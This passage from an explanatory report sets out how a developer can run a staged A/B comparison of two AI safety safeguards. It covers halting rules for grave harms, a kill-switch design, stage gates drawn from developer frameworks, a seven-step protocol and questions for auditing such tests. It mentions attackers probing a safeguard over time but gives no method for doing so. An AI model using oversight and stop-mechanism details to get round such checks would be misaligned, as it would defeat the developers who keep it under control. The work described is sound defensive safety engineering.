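The list of harms that halt the test after one occurrence has to be short. If it covered one harmful output in twenty, a test of 480,000 conversations would have a 97% chance of halting at least once. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would halt 38% of tests of that size, and one that occurs once in ten million would halt about 5%.

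Confirmation can take days, so the developer also needs a rule for the time before it arrives. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause a research activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The rule covers training and evaluation of its more capable models with tools, and OpenAI later extended it to other uses of Astra with tools. The same principle would suit a split between safeguards. At 100,000 conversations a day, about 2,100 take place in half an hour, compared with 300,000 during a three-day review.

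The stop command also has to work reliably. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that can stop further model outputs in a research workload within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each workload having its own off switch. A rollout could use the same design, because a bug in the experiment's software might otherwise disable the stop command. *Best Practices*, a chapter on online experiments, describes an "automated kill" that returns users to the safe state when a metric crosses a threshold.

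Moving everyone back to A after a harmful output helps only if A would have stopped it, which may not be obvious. The developer should therefore freeze the split, pause the affected feature or group of users if possible, and test both safeguards on the same case. If only B misses the harmful output, all traffic returns to A. If both miss it, the developer has to fix or restrict the system itself.

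### Developers' stage gates

AI developers already describe their releases as a series of gates. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model passes from research to use by employees and then to external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model can advance. It uses several layers of protection, relying more on isolation during training and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has broader access.

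These gates test whether the protections are sufficient, but a split only compares two safeguards. B could allow half as much harm as A and still be inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before a system with "High" capability is deployed. A developer with a rule like this can't split users between A and B until both have passed.

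OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to record why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. The assumptions behind a harm budget belong in such a document. For the first stage in the worked example, the assumptions are that B lets through at most 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations and that attackers won't quickly make it worse. If either assumption is wrong, the approval for the next stage should lapse.

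The users in the first external stage may not be a random sample. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). This limits exposure, but vetted partners are unlikely to attack a model the way the public does. A clean record with them is therefore weak evidence that the public stage can start large, and the developer should calculate the size of the first public stage as if B were new.

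The latest proposals would extend gates to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Competitive pressure could also lead a developer to shorten a stage or raise a harm budget halfway through a release, so it's best to set the stage lengths and the harm budget before any user is assigned to B.

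### A protocol for the running example

The plan below assumes 100,000 conversations a day and labels that arrive within a day.

1. **Test offline.** Put B through a shadow run or a replay, and drop it if it fails. Use the results to set a worst plausible rate for B, with an allowance for faults that only appear live.
2. **Write the plan.** It should define a harmful output, the unit of assignment, the budget of 20, the tolerance of 5%, the three looks, the ceiling on needless refusals and the list of grave harms. It should also name the person who can halt the test.
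3. **Run a capped first stage.** Give B 13,000 conversations in one day, then pause it until the labels are in. If B is better, each day of waiting on A costs 10 extra harmful outputs, so graders should label this batch first. Leave its results out of the final comparison, which assumes an equal split.
4. **Move to an equal split** of all the traffic if the budget allows it. Check the budget daily, and look at the difference at 24, 48 and 72 harmful outputs.
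5. **Tilt only if there's time for it to help.** Raising the leading safeguard's share to 70% after the first look would save at most about 5 extra harmful outputs here, because the test takes about four days on average. A tilt makes more sense in a test that lasts weeks. Anyone who uses one should clip the shares at 30% and 70%, change them at most once a week, and replace the 18-output rule with a test that accounts for the changing split.
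6. **Decide at 72 harmful outputs at the latest.** A lead of 18 is enough to claim a difference. With a smaller lead, the developer can't make that claim but still has to choose, and can reasonably pick the safeguard with fewer harmful outputs if its needless refusals are acceptable. If B really halves the harm, it will be ahead at that point more than 99% of the time.
7. **Keep a small comparison group.** After B wins, leaving 5% of traffic on A for a month produces about 15 extra harmful outputs. It gives about 85% power to confirm that B still lets through half as much harm once attackers have had time to study it. If A is a filter, running it in shadow answers much of the same question without exposing anyone.

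At this volume, the equal split can finish in under five days. Xu and colleagues advise running the most powerful split for at least a week, so that the results cover weekends and less frequent users. A full week without early stopping would produce about 11 more harmful outputs than ending at 480,000 conversations, and would raise the power to about 94%. That is probably worthwhile if the two safeguards might perform differently on different days, but wasteful if they judge text the same way all week.

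### Questions for anyone reporting such a test

- **How many harmful outputs did each arm produce?** "B halved the harm" could mean 60 against 30 or 2 against 1.
- **Who confirmed them, and did those people know which safeguard was in force?**
- **How many accounts produced them?** One persistent attacker can decide the result.
- **What was each arm's share in each period, and did the analysis compare the arms within periods?**
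- **How often did anyone look at the results, and what would have made them stop?** A planned rule and an unplanned stop on a good day can produce the same final counts.
- **If the test found no difference, how large a difference could it have detected?**
- **What did the plan say to do if the result was unclear?** A default of releasing B can turn a lack of evidence into an approval.
- **How many harmless requests did each safeguard refuse?**
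- **Did both safeguards meet the developer's own standard before the test began?**
- **Did anyone halt the test, change a share by hand or patch a safeguard?** If so, the report should give the results before and after separately.
- **How long did attackers have to practise against B, and does its advantage persist in the comparison group?**
- **Has the developer compared these safeguards before?** Someone who runs five tests of equally good safeguards and reports the best one has about a 23% chance of a false positive.
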